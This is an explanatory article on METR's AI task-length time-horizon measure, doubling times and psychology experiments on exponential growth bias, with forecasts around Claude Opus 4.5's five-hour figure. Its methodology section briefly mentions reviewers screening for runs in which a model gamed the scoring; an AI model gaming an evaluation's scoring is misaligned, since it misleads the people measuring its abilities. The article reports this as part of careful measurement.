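# Why people underreact to fast growth in AI capability, and how to read a curve when single data points are noisy

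## Growth curves, doubling times and the measure of AI task length

A growth curve shows how a quantity changes over time. In artificial intelligence (AI), the quantity is usually some measure of what the best available system can do, and developers add a point every few months when they release a stronger system. The most cited curve comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates other organisations' AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then uses those times to estimate how long a task an AI system can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

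People usually underestimate the result of repeated doubling, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. When a measure keeps doubling, a single figure, such as "this system can do five-hour tasks", is also hard to interpret without knowing how fast the measure has been rising and how accurately it was measured.

### Four kinds of growth

A quantity y starts at the value a, and t is the time since the start. The doubling time T is the time y takes to double.

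- Linear growth adds the same amount b in every period: y = a + b·t.
- Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period, so that T never changes: y = a · 2^(t/T).
- Super-exponential growth has a doubling time that itself gets shorter. Many formulas do this; a simple one is y = a · 2^(t/T + c·t²), with c a small positive number.
- Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling L: y = L / (1 + (L/a − 1) · 2^(−t/T)).

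The table starts all four curves at 1, with b = 1, T = 1, c = 0.01 and a ceiling of 1,000.

| Period | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 17.9 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 82 | 60 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 399 | 204 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 506 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 11,113 | 804 |

Linear growth can be ruled out almost immediately, but the super-exponential and logistic values stay within 12% of the exponential one up to period 4. At period 8, after the quantity has grown more than 200-fold, the super-exponential value is still only about twice the logistic value, so the two can't be distinguished using a measurement that might be off by a factor of two. By period 12, the super-exponential value is fourteen times the logistic value.

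The curves look alike at first because c·t² is close to zero while t is small, which makes the super-exponential curve nearly exponential. The logistic curve is also nearly exponential while y is far below the ceiling, because the 1 in its formula's denominator is then negligible.

Kwa and colleagues met this problem in their own data. An exponential fitted very well, while a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted badly. But they had only 12 frontier models (the most capable ones of their time), and they judged that a more flexible curve would probably follow the noise. They also wrote that without any sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible" to predict when or whether a plateau will come. METR's page of new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives a practical reason why: if an S-curve is fitted to data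 from its left side only, tiny changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings. So although a good exponential fit is solid evidence about the past slope, it is rather weak evidence that the curve won't later bend up or down.

### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

Two readings are enough to estimate a rough doubling time, T. The binary logarithm, log2, counts doublings, so log2(8) is 3 because 8 is 1 doubled three times. Dividing the elapsed time by log2 of the growth factor gives T. In January 2026, for example, a researcher who co-wrote the time-horizon paper put the growth since its release nine months earlier at about sixfold (METR, 2026). Sixfold growth is 2.6 doublings, so each doubling took about three and a half months.

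On METR's measure, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could handle tasks of about 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, could handle tasks of about 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. On an ordinary axis tall enough for o3, GPT-2 and most of its successors appear close to zero. A logarithmic scale solves this by showing equal ratios as equal distances, so the step from 1 minute to 2 minutes takes up as much height as the step from 1 hour to 2 hours. On this scale, exponential growth is a straight line, super-exponential growth curves upward, and logistic growth flattens.

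A straight line has a level, where it stands now, and a slope, how fast it rises. On a logarithmic scale, the slope is the number of doublings per year. The scale also makes a change of pace easier to see, such as the steeper stretch of METR's series from 2024 onward that foxphilip points to in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers. Its drawback is that the latest doubling looks no bigger than the first, although in absolute terms it adds as much as the quantity's entire previous size.

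### What an error in the level costs, and what an error in the slope costs

If a quantity grows exponentially with doubling time T and stands at y today, it will reach a target Y after log2(Y/y) doublings, which takes T · log2(Y/y).

Now suppose the measured level y is too high by a factor of k, so that the true level is y/k. The wait becomes T · log2(k·Y/y), which equals T · log2(Y/y) + T · log2(k). Correcting the error therefore moves the date later by log2(k) doubling times, however far away the target is. If the measurement is too high by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time. If it is too high by a factor of ten, the date moves by 3.3 doubling times.

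An error in the slope has a different effect, because the resulting error in the forecast date grows with the number of doublings remaining. If the true doubling time is m times the assumed one, the whole wait is m times as long as forecast.

Kwa and colleagues ask when AI will reach tasks of one working month (167 hours), starting from o1's measured task length of 39 minutes. That is about 8 doublings, or 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. The date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true task length were half the measured one, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

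The same arithmetic applies to disagreements about how reliable a system has to be. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap between succeeding half the time and succeeding 80% of the time at two doublings in task length. At seven months per doubling, AI would take 14 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time.

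The level rule holds only if the doubling time is constant and the error shifts the whole series alike. If only the newest point is wrong, the slope fitted through it is wrong too. Much of the error in METR's data seems to be shared across models. Tasks that take people equally long differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so a batch that is easy for AI raises every model's result. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than any single model's value.

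*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, supports them. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through to the end results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the levels by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings by the rule above. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time itself could be off if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be checked with the public data.

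### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, the worker infers rules from examples and writes a Python script that uses them to convert data from one format to another. In an eight-hour task, the worker makes a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Software scores nearly all of the results.

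METR then pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the same tasks and times them. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no usable human time, its staff estimate one. This is common for the longest tasks, where human attempts cost the most. When METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, in a version it calls Time Horizon 1.1, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

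Next, the AI system attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's later practice. It uses a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands and see the results. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task gives partial scores, a run succeeds when its score reaches human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring.

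To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability p of success on a task of human length d:

p = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^β)

The fit finds two numbers for each model. When d equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. (This curve runs over task length, and its shape has no bearing on whether progress over the years is logistic.)

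The formula gives a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86 a 36% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which p reaches 0.8, is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, although both had grown at nearly the same rate.

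Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon plotted against its release date. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeats the whole calculation 10,000 times on random redraws of the tasks and runs. The doubling time in the original paper was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values plausible given sampling error) of 166 to 240 days.

### What a time horizon does not mean

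A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the AI works on it. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in 2026 misread the measure, describing the question behind the chart as how long agents could work before getting stuck. METR also doesn't count a series of short jobs as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

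A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do every two-hour task. The introduction to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by a research institute that collects AI test results, overstates the measure by tying it to the longest task a model can complete. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

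Measured task length also depends on which people are timed. METR's paid testers start each task without prior context, as a new hire would. On a handful of real repairs to METR's own software, such outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI systems' results matched the outsiders' times much better than the maintainers'. Real work is also messier, with unclear goals and no automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems succeeded less often on the messier tasks in their set, but improved at a similar rate on them. METR expects horizons outside software to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

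Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from the AI models' results and compared that with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose at all. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Several AI models from 2023 and 2024 had horizons in that range, so some of the doublings in those years probably required little improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, since their statistical models do not use release dates.

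Their method, item-response theory, comes from standardised testing. It uses right and wrong answers to estimate every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty together. Epoch AI similarly combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Nguyen and Fithian explain that the ECI can draw on so many tests because it does not tie ability to an outside unit such as human hours, but that this also makes its numbers harder to interpret. A score has no everyday meaning by itself and is informative only when compared with other models' scores or used to measure the slope over time.

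### METR's published doubling times

The figures METR published in January 2026 depend heavily on the starting year. The last two columns convert the newer figures into growth per year and the time needed for eight doublings, which would take task length from o1's 39 minutes to a working month.

| Models released | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year | Eight doublings |
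|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 4.3 years |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold | 2.9 years |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.9 years |

Much of the apparent disagreement in public accounts comes from this choice. Foxphilip's explainer gives a doubling time of seven months for the long-run trend, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, which is close to the fit from 2023.

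The change of task set also changed the slope. On the new tasks, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. This effect is hidden in the long series because METR kept the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The doubling times also predate a correction made in March 2026. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so the corrected slopes are a little gentler than those in the table.

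Super-exponential growth would make the doubling time shorten as the starting year moves forward. So would a single switch from one exponential to a steeper one. foxphilip suggests such a switch and credits the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the faster trend when they fitted it to seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. By January 2026 there were more models, but they were closer to the limit of what the tasks could measure, and METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

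## Experiments on how people judge fast growth

Psychologists have studied exponential growth bias since 1975, when Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on it. They showed psychology students at Pennsylvania State University an invented pollution index for 1970 to 1974, with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive prediction for 1979. The index grew 2.7-fold each year, so the correct answer is about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave less than half of the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth, which on this index means below 2,200. The index doubled about every eight months, slightly more slowly than METR's time horizon has since 2019.

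The participants did more than extend a straight line. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) describe a model in which people multiply by the same factor in every period, but the factor is too small. If a series grows by a factor of e^b per period, people continue it with the factor α · e^(β·b), where α is 1 or a little more and β is typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, b is 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a participant would multiply by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and arrive at about 400 for 1979, as if the index doubled every 42 months instead of every 8.

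More data points did not improve people's forecasts, but presenting growth as a shrinking quantity did. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) used measures such as land per person instead of people per square kilometre. Participants saw values for 1971 to 1975 and predicted either the value for 1980 or the year the series would reach a certain level. Their errors were considerably smaller than with rising numbers, and about a quarter of the participants in the numerical tasks gave mathematically correct answers.

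### Growth rates, doubling times and dates

The COVID-19 epidemic let researchers test people on an exponential process they were already following. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) gave 459 non-STEM university students an epidemic problem on 25 and 26 March 2020, while schools and non-essential shops in Switzerland were closed. In the problem, a country has 974 cases, and the number grows by 26% a day, which means it doubles every three days. Measures such as social distancing would cut the growth to 9% a day, so that cases double every eight days. The students had to estimate, without a calculator, the fast growth, the slow growth and the benefit of slowing down.

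Schonger and Sele showed each student one of four wordings. They stated growth as either a daily rate or a doubling time, and asked for either the number of cases after 30 days or the number of days until a million cases. Each cell below gives the share of students who underestimated the growth (or the benefit), followed by the median answer.

| Question | Daily rate, answer in cases | Doubling time, answer in cases | Correct number of cases | Daily rate, answer in days | Doubling time, answer in days | Correct number of days |
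|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 65%; 5,000 | 41%; 15,000 | 13,000 | 54%; 90 | 28%; 80 | 80 |
| Fast growth | 90%; 15,000 | 67%; 256,000 | 1,000,000 | 42%; 30 | 21%; 30 | 30 |
| Benefit of slowing | 94%; 8,600 | 87%; 82,000 | 985,000 | 44%; 60 | 36%; 50 | 50 |

When growth was fast, stating a doubling time instead of a daily rate reduced the share of students whose answers were too low from 90% to 67%. The median answer rose 17-fold but was still only about a quarter of the correct number. When growth was slow, stating a doubling time eliminated the typical underestimate. Cases multiplied about a thousandfold in 30 days under fast growth and about thirteenfold under slow growth, so the change in wording seems to be enough to correct the typical underestimate over three or four doublings but not over ten.

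The students did much better when they had to give a date. Getting from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings, which is 30 days at three days each and 80 days at eight days each. Students only had to count the doublings and multiply once. In the two wordings that asked for days, the share of students who underestimated growth was mostly near or below 50%, about what unbiased guessing would produce. However, errors look smaller in days than in cases. A student who answers 90 days instead of 80 for slow growth is off by a factor of 2.4 in cases. Schonger and Sele therefore compare the shares of biased answers across the two kinds of question rather than the medians.

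A person who has only a growth rate can estimate the doubling time with the rule of 72, by dividing 72 by the percentage rate. For example, something that grows 9% a day doubles in about eight days. Schonger and Sele recommend the rule, as does the epidemiologist Kucharski in *Exponentially counterintuitive*.

Students made their largest errors when estimating the benefit of slowing growth. Slowing the epidemic from 26% to 9% a day would prevent almost all of the million cases, yet the median student who saw daily rates put the benefit at 8,600 cases, less than 1% of the true figure. Some of this error follows from underestimating fast growth, since anyone who expects 15,000 cases can't expect to prevent more than 15,000. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested whether this explained the whole error by comparing each student's answer with the difference between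 their own estimates for fast and slow growth. Among students who were asked about the benefit first, the fitted answer was only 37% of that difference with daily rates and 14% with doubling times. Among students who had already estimated both kinds of growth, it was 69% and 81%. People apparently judge the effect of a change in growth rate badly unless they first estimate the outcome at both rates.

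The equivalent question about AI is how much it matters whether the time horizon doubles every seven months or every four. Over three years, the first rate gives 35-fold growth and the second gives 512-fold.

The students showed the bias even though most of them knew about it. When Schonger and Sele asked how others had answered the question about fast growth, 83% of those who saw daily rates and 91% of those who saw doubling times said that most answers would be too low. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer found that participants also strongly overestimated the accuracy of their own answers, even with a financial incentive. The paper notes that a pocket calculator can solve arithmetic problems but not conceptual ones, such as a general misunderstanding of exponential growth.

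### Logarithmic axes

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. A logarithmic axis should help, since it turns exponential growth into a straight line.

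*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found that a graph's vertical axis affects how people forecast growth. In April 2020, the researchers showed 122 volunteers graphs of the first 20 days of an invented epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The graphs had either a linear or a logarithmic axis, and the volunteers were told beforehand how logarithmic axes work. Each axis ended either at 1,000 cases, to suit the data, or at 10,000, as if to leave room for a country with a more advanced outbreak. People underestimated growth most when the axis was linear and ended at 10,000, because the curve then looked almost flat. With a logarithmic axis, the range made no difference, and forecasts for the slowest of the five epidemics (31% a day on average) were close to correct. For the three fastest epidemics, the logarithmic axis clearly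 improved forecasts only in comparison with the linear axis that ended at 10,000.

Hutzler and colleagues made the growth rates fall steadily, as they did in the real epidemic. On a logarithmic axis, such a curve bends slightly downward, so anyone who continued it as a straight line would forecast too high. Some of the accurate forecasts may therefore have combined this error with an underestimate that cancelled it out.

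A Lithuanian experiment showed that a logarithmic axis has drawbacks for readers. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) gave 95 students of foreign languages or computer science a graph of invented daily new infections in Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland. The Czech outbreak followed the same path as the Spanish one but started later, and the Finnish outbreak was smaller. Half of the students saw the graph with a linear axis and half with a logarithmic one.

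| Task | Correct with a linear axis | Correct with a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read off Spain's new cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Tell in which of two periods Spain's cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Tell how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Tell whether Czech cases would grow like Spain's or Finland's | 60% | 96% |

Many of the students with the logarithmic axis read a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it was about 300. Someone making the same mistake on a chart of AI task lengths would read a point halfway between 1 hour and 10 hours as 5.5 hours, when it is about 3 hours. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even professional ecologists read graphs more accurately with linear axes.

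The students also had to forecast the number of Czech cases on day 10. The correct answer was 640. With the linear axis, the language students guessed 282 on average and the computer scientists 414. With the logarithmic axis, both groups guessed too high. So the logarithmic axis helped people recognise a common slope, but it made levels harder to read and didn't give them accurate numerical forecasts.

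The answers improved after two slides of instruction. Among students with the linear axis, the average forecast rose to 406 for the language students and 615 for the computer scientists. The computer scientists had done no better than the language students at first, but they learned more from the slides. Every student received the instruction and then answered the same questions about the same data, with extra gridlines, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

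### Whether correcting the error changes opinions

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested whether understanding growth better affects what action people support. They ran three studies in the second half of March 2020 with Americans recruited through Amazon MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

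In the first study, participants estimated the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates formed a nearly straight line that was too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, understating the growth over the period by 46%. Conservatives understated the growth more than liberals, although they gave higher figures for the first days. Their mistake was mainly in the slope. A person who makes this mistake can be quite worried about the current level and still be unprepared for the following week.

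In the second study, Lammers and colleagues warned half of the participants that many people wrongly imagine cases growing at a constant pace, and told them that cases were doubling every three days. The warning partly corrected their estimates, and they supported social distancing more strongly than the other participants did (p = 0.019, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the warning had no effect).

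The third study is better evidence, because every participant received the same current number of cases and the same doubling time of three days. Half of the participants then estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead in one step, and the other half first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. The step-by-step group's final estimates were 173% higher, and that group supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024). A statistical analysis indicated that the higher estimates accounted for the stronger support.

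Jäckle and Ettensperger repeated the third study in November 2020 with 128 students in Germany (*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, 2021). Most of the students had recently learned about exponential functions at school and had heard about doubling times in the news for months, but the students still underestimated the growth. Those who got a hint to double the number every three days, and space to write down the intermediate steps, gave estimates 142% higher on average than students without help.

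The effect on opinions was less consistent. The students who had help approved more strongly of limits on private contacts (p = 0.037), but Jäckle and Ettensperger found no significant difference for closing restaurants, compulsory masks or a mix of classroom and remote teaching. Lammers and colleagues had averaged several measures into one rating, which would hide such a pattern. Even if the help had no effect on opinions, at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value of 0.037 or lower about one time in seven. The sample was also small, so the tests could have missed real effects on the other measures.

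Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and suspect that 10–15% of those participants didn't read the questions properly or clicked at random. Careless answers to such questions tend to be far too high, so they raise the average instead of cancelling out. People's estimates improved a lot in both countries, but the change in their opinions is smaller and less certain, even for a disease that threatened them personally.

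### Why people draw the curve too flat

One explanation is that people add where they should multiply. Kucharski attributes this to familiarity. A bath that runs for twice as long uses twice as much water, and most everyday quantities behave the same way. He also describes research suggesting the habit is learned. American kindergarten children place numbers on a line according to their ratios, but by second grade they space them evenly.

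The Swiss answers fit this explanation fairly well. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day would give about 8,600 cases after 30 days, and the median answer was 15,000. Schonger and Sele describe a formula by Levy and Tasoff in which a person's estimate is a weighted average of exponential and linear growth. To match the median answers to the daily-rate questions, the weight on exponential growth would have to be 15% for the slow epidemic and less than 1% for the fast one. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, in which people use a growth factor that is too small, β would have to be 0.63 for slow growth and 0.39 for fast growth (with α = 1), so neither formula matches both answers with a single setting. Schonger and Sele call such formulas "as-if" models because they predict people's answers but are not meant to describe how people think.

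Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the latest value and don't move far enough from it. This would produce trend damping, where people who extend a series by judgment draw it flatter than its past slope, so their forecasts are too low for rising series and too high for falling ones. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* (Tsaneva-Atanasova, Kusev and colleagues, 2018) uses the average of recent values as the anchor, which makes the starting point even lower in a fast-growing series. For example, the last three values of the pollution index average 74, half the latest value. Anchoring could also explain why people do better with falling numbers, because a quantity shrinking towards zero has little further to fall.

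*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) compares anchoring with two other explanations for damping. Participants may adjust each forecast towards the average trend they have seen in the experiment, which would make damping partly a product of the experiment itself. Or people may have adapted to a world in which trends usually flatten. Damping would then be a sensible habit that looks like an error only when a researcher has generated the series from a formula.

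In the later slides *Judgment in forecasting*, Harvey (2019) reports that people flatten accelerating trends most. They also flatten straight trends, unlike the participants in Ciccione and colleagues' study, but make very shallow ones steeper. Anchoring on the latest value can't explain the steepening by itself, because it can only pull a forecast towards no change. The steepening makes sense if people have a typical slope in mind and pull every forecast towards it. Harvey suggests that experience leads people to expect an accelerating trend to follow an S-curve or turn as part of a long cycle.

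Forecasters are often right to expect a trend to flatten. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, damped the trends in their forecasts of 1,001 time series and improved accuracy, particularly for dates far ahead.

But a sensible expectation that growth will slow can't explain all the experimental results. The Swiss students all faced the same epidemic, because growing 26% a day is the same as doubling every three days. If they had answered low because real epidemics slow down, the wording shouldn't have mattered, yet the median answer was 15,000 cases with one wording and 256,000 with the other. The students who gave dates also wouldn't have arrived at exactly the 30 days that uninterrupted growth implies. Much of the error in these tasks must therefore come from difficulty with the calculation. Adaptation is more plausible for open forecasts, where people see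 a series and nobody tells them the growth will continue.

### What carries over to AI figures

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or paid online workers. They judged invented epidemics, the coronavirus or series of numbers generated by a formula, and none of the experiments used AI figures.

People probably have the same difficulty with repeated multiplication when they judge AI progress, since it appeared across several topics and among people with mathematical training. METR states its trend as a doubling time, which is more helpful, but two-thirds of the Swiss students still answered too low when they had to imagine ten doublings. Ten doublings from o1's 39 minutes would mean tasks that take four working months. The students' results suggest that people will answer "when will AI reach tasks of a month?" better than "how long will the tasks be in three years?",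 at least if they take the doubling time as given.

Other conditions differ for AI. An infected person is easy to picture, but a 50% time horizon is an unfamiliar unit, and a low forecast may come from misunderstanding it. In March 2020, Americans could watch cases double twice within a week, whereas a measure that doubles every few months gives people far less practice. Such practice may matter. Lammers and colleagues cite a study in which Israelis who had lived through the high inflation of the early 1980s were more receptive to information that corrects the bias. AI measurements are also noisy, and Ciccione and colleagues found consistent underestimation when data were noisy.

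The most important difference is that no one can tell a forecaster that AI progress will continue at its past rate. A forecast below the trend may be a reasoned judgment that growth will slow, so it isn't evidence of bias by itself. Converting the forecast into a doubling time helps distinguish reasoned judgment from bias. Someone who expects a five-hour time horizon to reach ten hours in two years is predicting a doubling time of 24 months, compared with seven months since 2019 and about four in METR's fit from 2023. If they expected such a slowdown, they can give reasons for it, but if the 24-month figure surprises them, they have probably misjudged the growth. Kucharski recommends writing predictions down because people who failed to imagine exponential growth may later fail to remember it.

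All of these participants had at least a growth rate or several past values to work from. Readers of a news report that gives only the latest time horizon, such as five hours, have neither.

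## The five-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On 19 December, METR added the model to its chart with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had published until then. A year earlier, the longest horizon had been about 40 minutes. Rounded to five hours, the new figure still sounds modest because it is less than one working day.

### How precise the figure was

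METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, a main author of the original paper wrote in a note for METR that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The estimate was this uncertain partly because only 14 of the 170 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR can't find a model's upper limit without enough tasks that the model fails.

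The estimate moved little when METR changed its tools. On the old tasks, new testing software lowered it from 289 minutes to 270. When METR released the larger set of 228 tasks, it reported 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Conventions matter about as much as the tools do. For example, using an ordinary average of the human times instead of the geometric mean would increase the measured task lengths by about 25%.

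At 80% success, the horizon of Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes. Its 50% horizon was about eleven times longer, compared with the usual four to six times. This gap implies an exponent β of about 0.59 in METR's formula, which means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The fitted curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance on a one-hour task and a 43% chance on an eight-hour one. With a curve this flat, a small change in the success rate also moves the 50% horizon a lot. If the model had succeeded on 55% of five-hour tasks instead of 50%, with the same β, its horizon would have been nearly seven hours.

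METR reads both horizons off one curve with two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent measurements. Better results on long tasks can flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon, even if the model does just as well on short tasks. The 27-minute figure is therefore weak evidence about short tasks, though it shows that the model was far from reliable on tasks of several hours.

### Three ways to continue the series

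OpenAI released o1, the model with the 40-minute horizon, in December 2024 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Over the following year, the horizon grew by a little over four hours. Someone who expects linear growth would add the same again and predict about 9 hours for November 2026, or 10 if they start from the 320 minutes of the larger task set. Someone who expects exponential growth would instead use the 7.5-fold increase, about one doubling every four months, and predict 40 hours. The long-run doubling time of seven months gives 16 hours.

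| Date | Straight line | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| May 2026 | 7 hours | 9 hours | 13 hours |
| November 2026 | 9 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| November 2027 | 14 hours | 54 hours | 320 hours |

The straight line and the four-month doubling pass through the same two points, but after two years the line gives less than two working days and the doubling gives about two working months.

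On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with an estimate of at least 16 hours, the most its tasks can measure reliably. This is above all three forecasts for that month, but the five-hour starting point was uncertain. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was 6.2 hours, doubling every four months would reach 16 hours by May. Doubling every seven months would require a starting horizon of 9.3 hours, and the straight line would require 11.2 hours, which is close to the top of METR's interval. The straight line therefore fits worst, though this one comparison can't rule it out.

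The forecasts for November 2026 are harder to check. The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, so METR could not have used them to measure a 40-hour horizon. Nguyen and Fithian also note that the original chart ended with Mythos.

In September 2025, before Opus 4.5 came out, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, published the essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared the trend METR had published that March with the models released since, and found them on the trend or slightly above it. Extending the trend, he predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

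GPT-5, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes, so reaching eight hours would take 1.8 doublings. That would happen around August 2026 with a seven-month doubling time and around March with a four-month one, while a straight line from o1 through GPT-5 would take until the end of 2027. METR's central estimates passed eight hours in February 2026, when it put Claude Opus 4.6 at twelve hours, though that estimate was very uncertain. Schrittwieser works for a company that sells these models, but his forecast gave a date and a number, and on the 50% measure it came true early.

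### Why five hours does not feel urgent

Schrittwieser compares the reception of AI progress with the first weeks of COVID-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility even though the growth in cases already pointed to one. Read, a writer on internet culture, notes in *A.I.'s pandemic moment* that this comparison has become a favourite among AI enthusiasts. The comparison explains little by itself, because people can underrate a growing number for several reasons. Psychologists have studied some of these reasons using consumer products, gambles and weather, but none of the studies below asked people about AI.

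The simplest explanation for the underreaction is that people look at the current level and ignore how fast it is growing. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, an opinion essay, cites early press reports that called alarm about COVID-19 premature because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. Laboratory experiments on exponential growth support this explanation well.

People who do attend to growth can overstate it. The same essay rounds METR's seven-month doubling time to two doublings a year and concludes that task lengths will grow a millionfold in a decade. Without the rounding, the factor is about 145,000. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth, then treats a tripled time horizon as a tripling of capability. METR warns against such conversions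 in its note. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, partly because failures on longer tasks can take people more time to repair.

Five hours can also seem short because it fits inside a working day and because hours give a smaller number than minutes. *How to Make a 29% Increase Look Bigger* (Pandelaere, Briers and Lembregts, 2011) found that differences between products look larger in smaller units, such as when a warranty is given in months instead of years, because people pay attention to the number and neglect the unit. Reminding them of the other unit removed the effect. AI task lengths are especially prone to this because writers change the unit as the tasks get longer. When the horizon went from 40 minutes to 5 hours and then to 2 working days, the numbers got smaller, although the last task is 24 times as long as the first. A reader can avoid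 the effect by putting all three in minutes: 40, 300 and 960.

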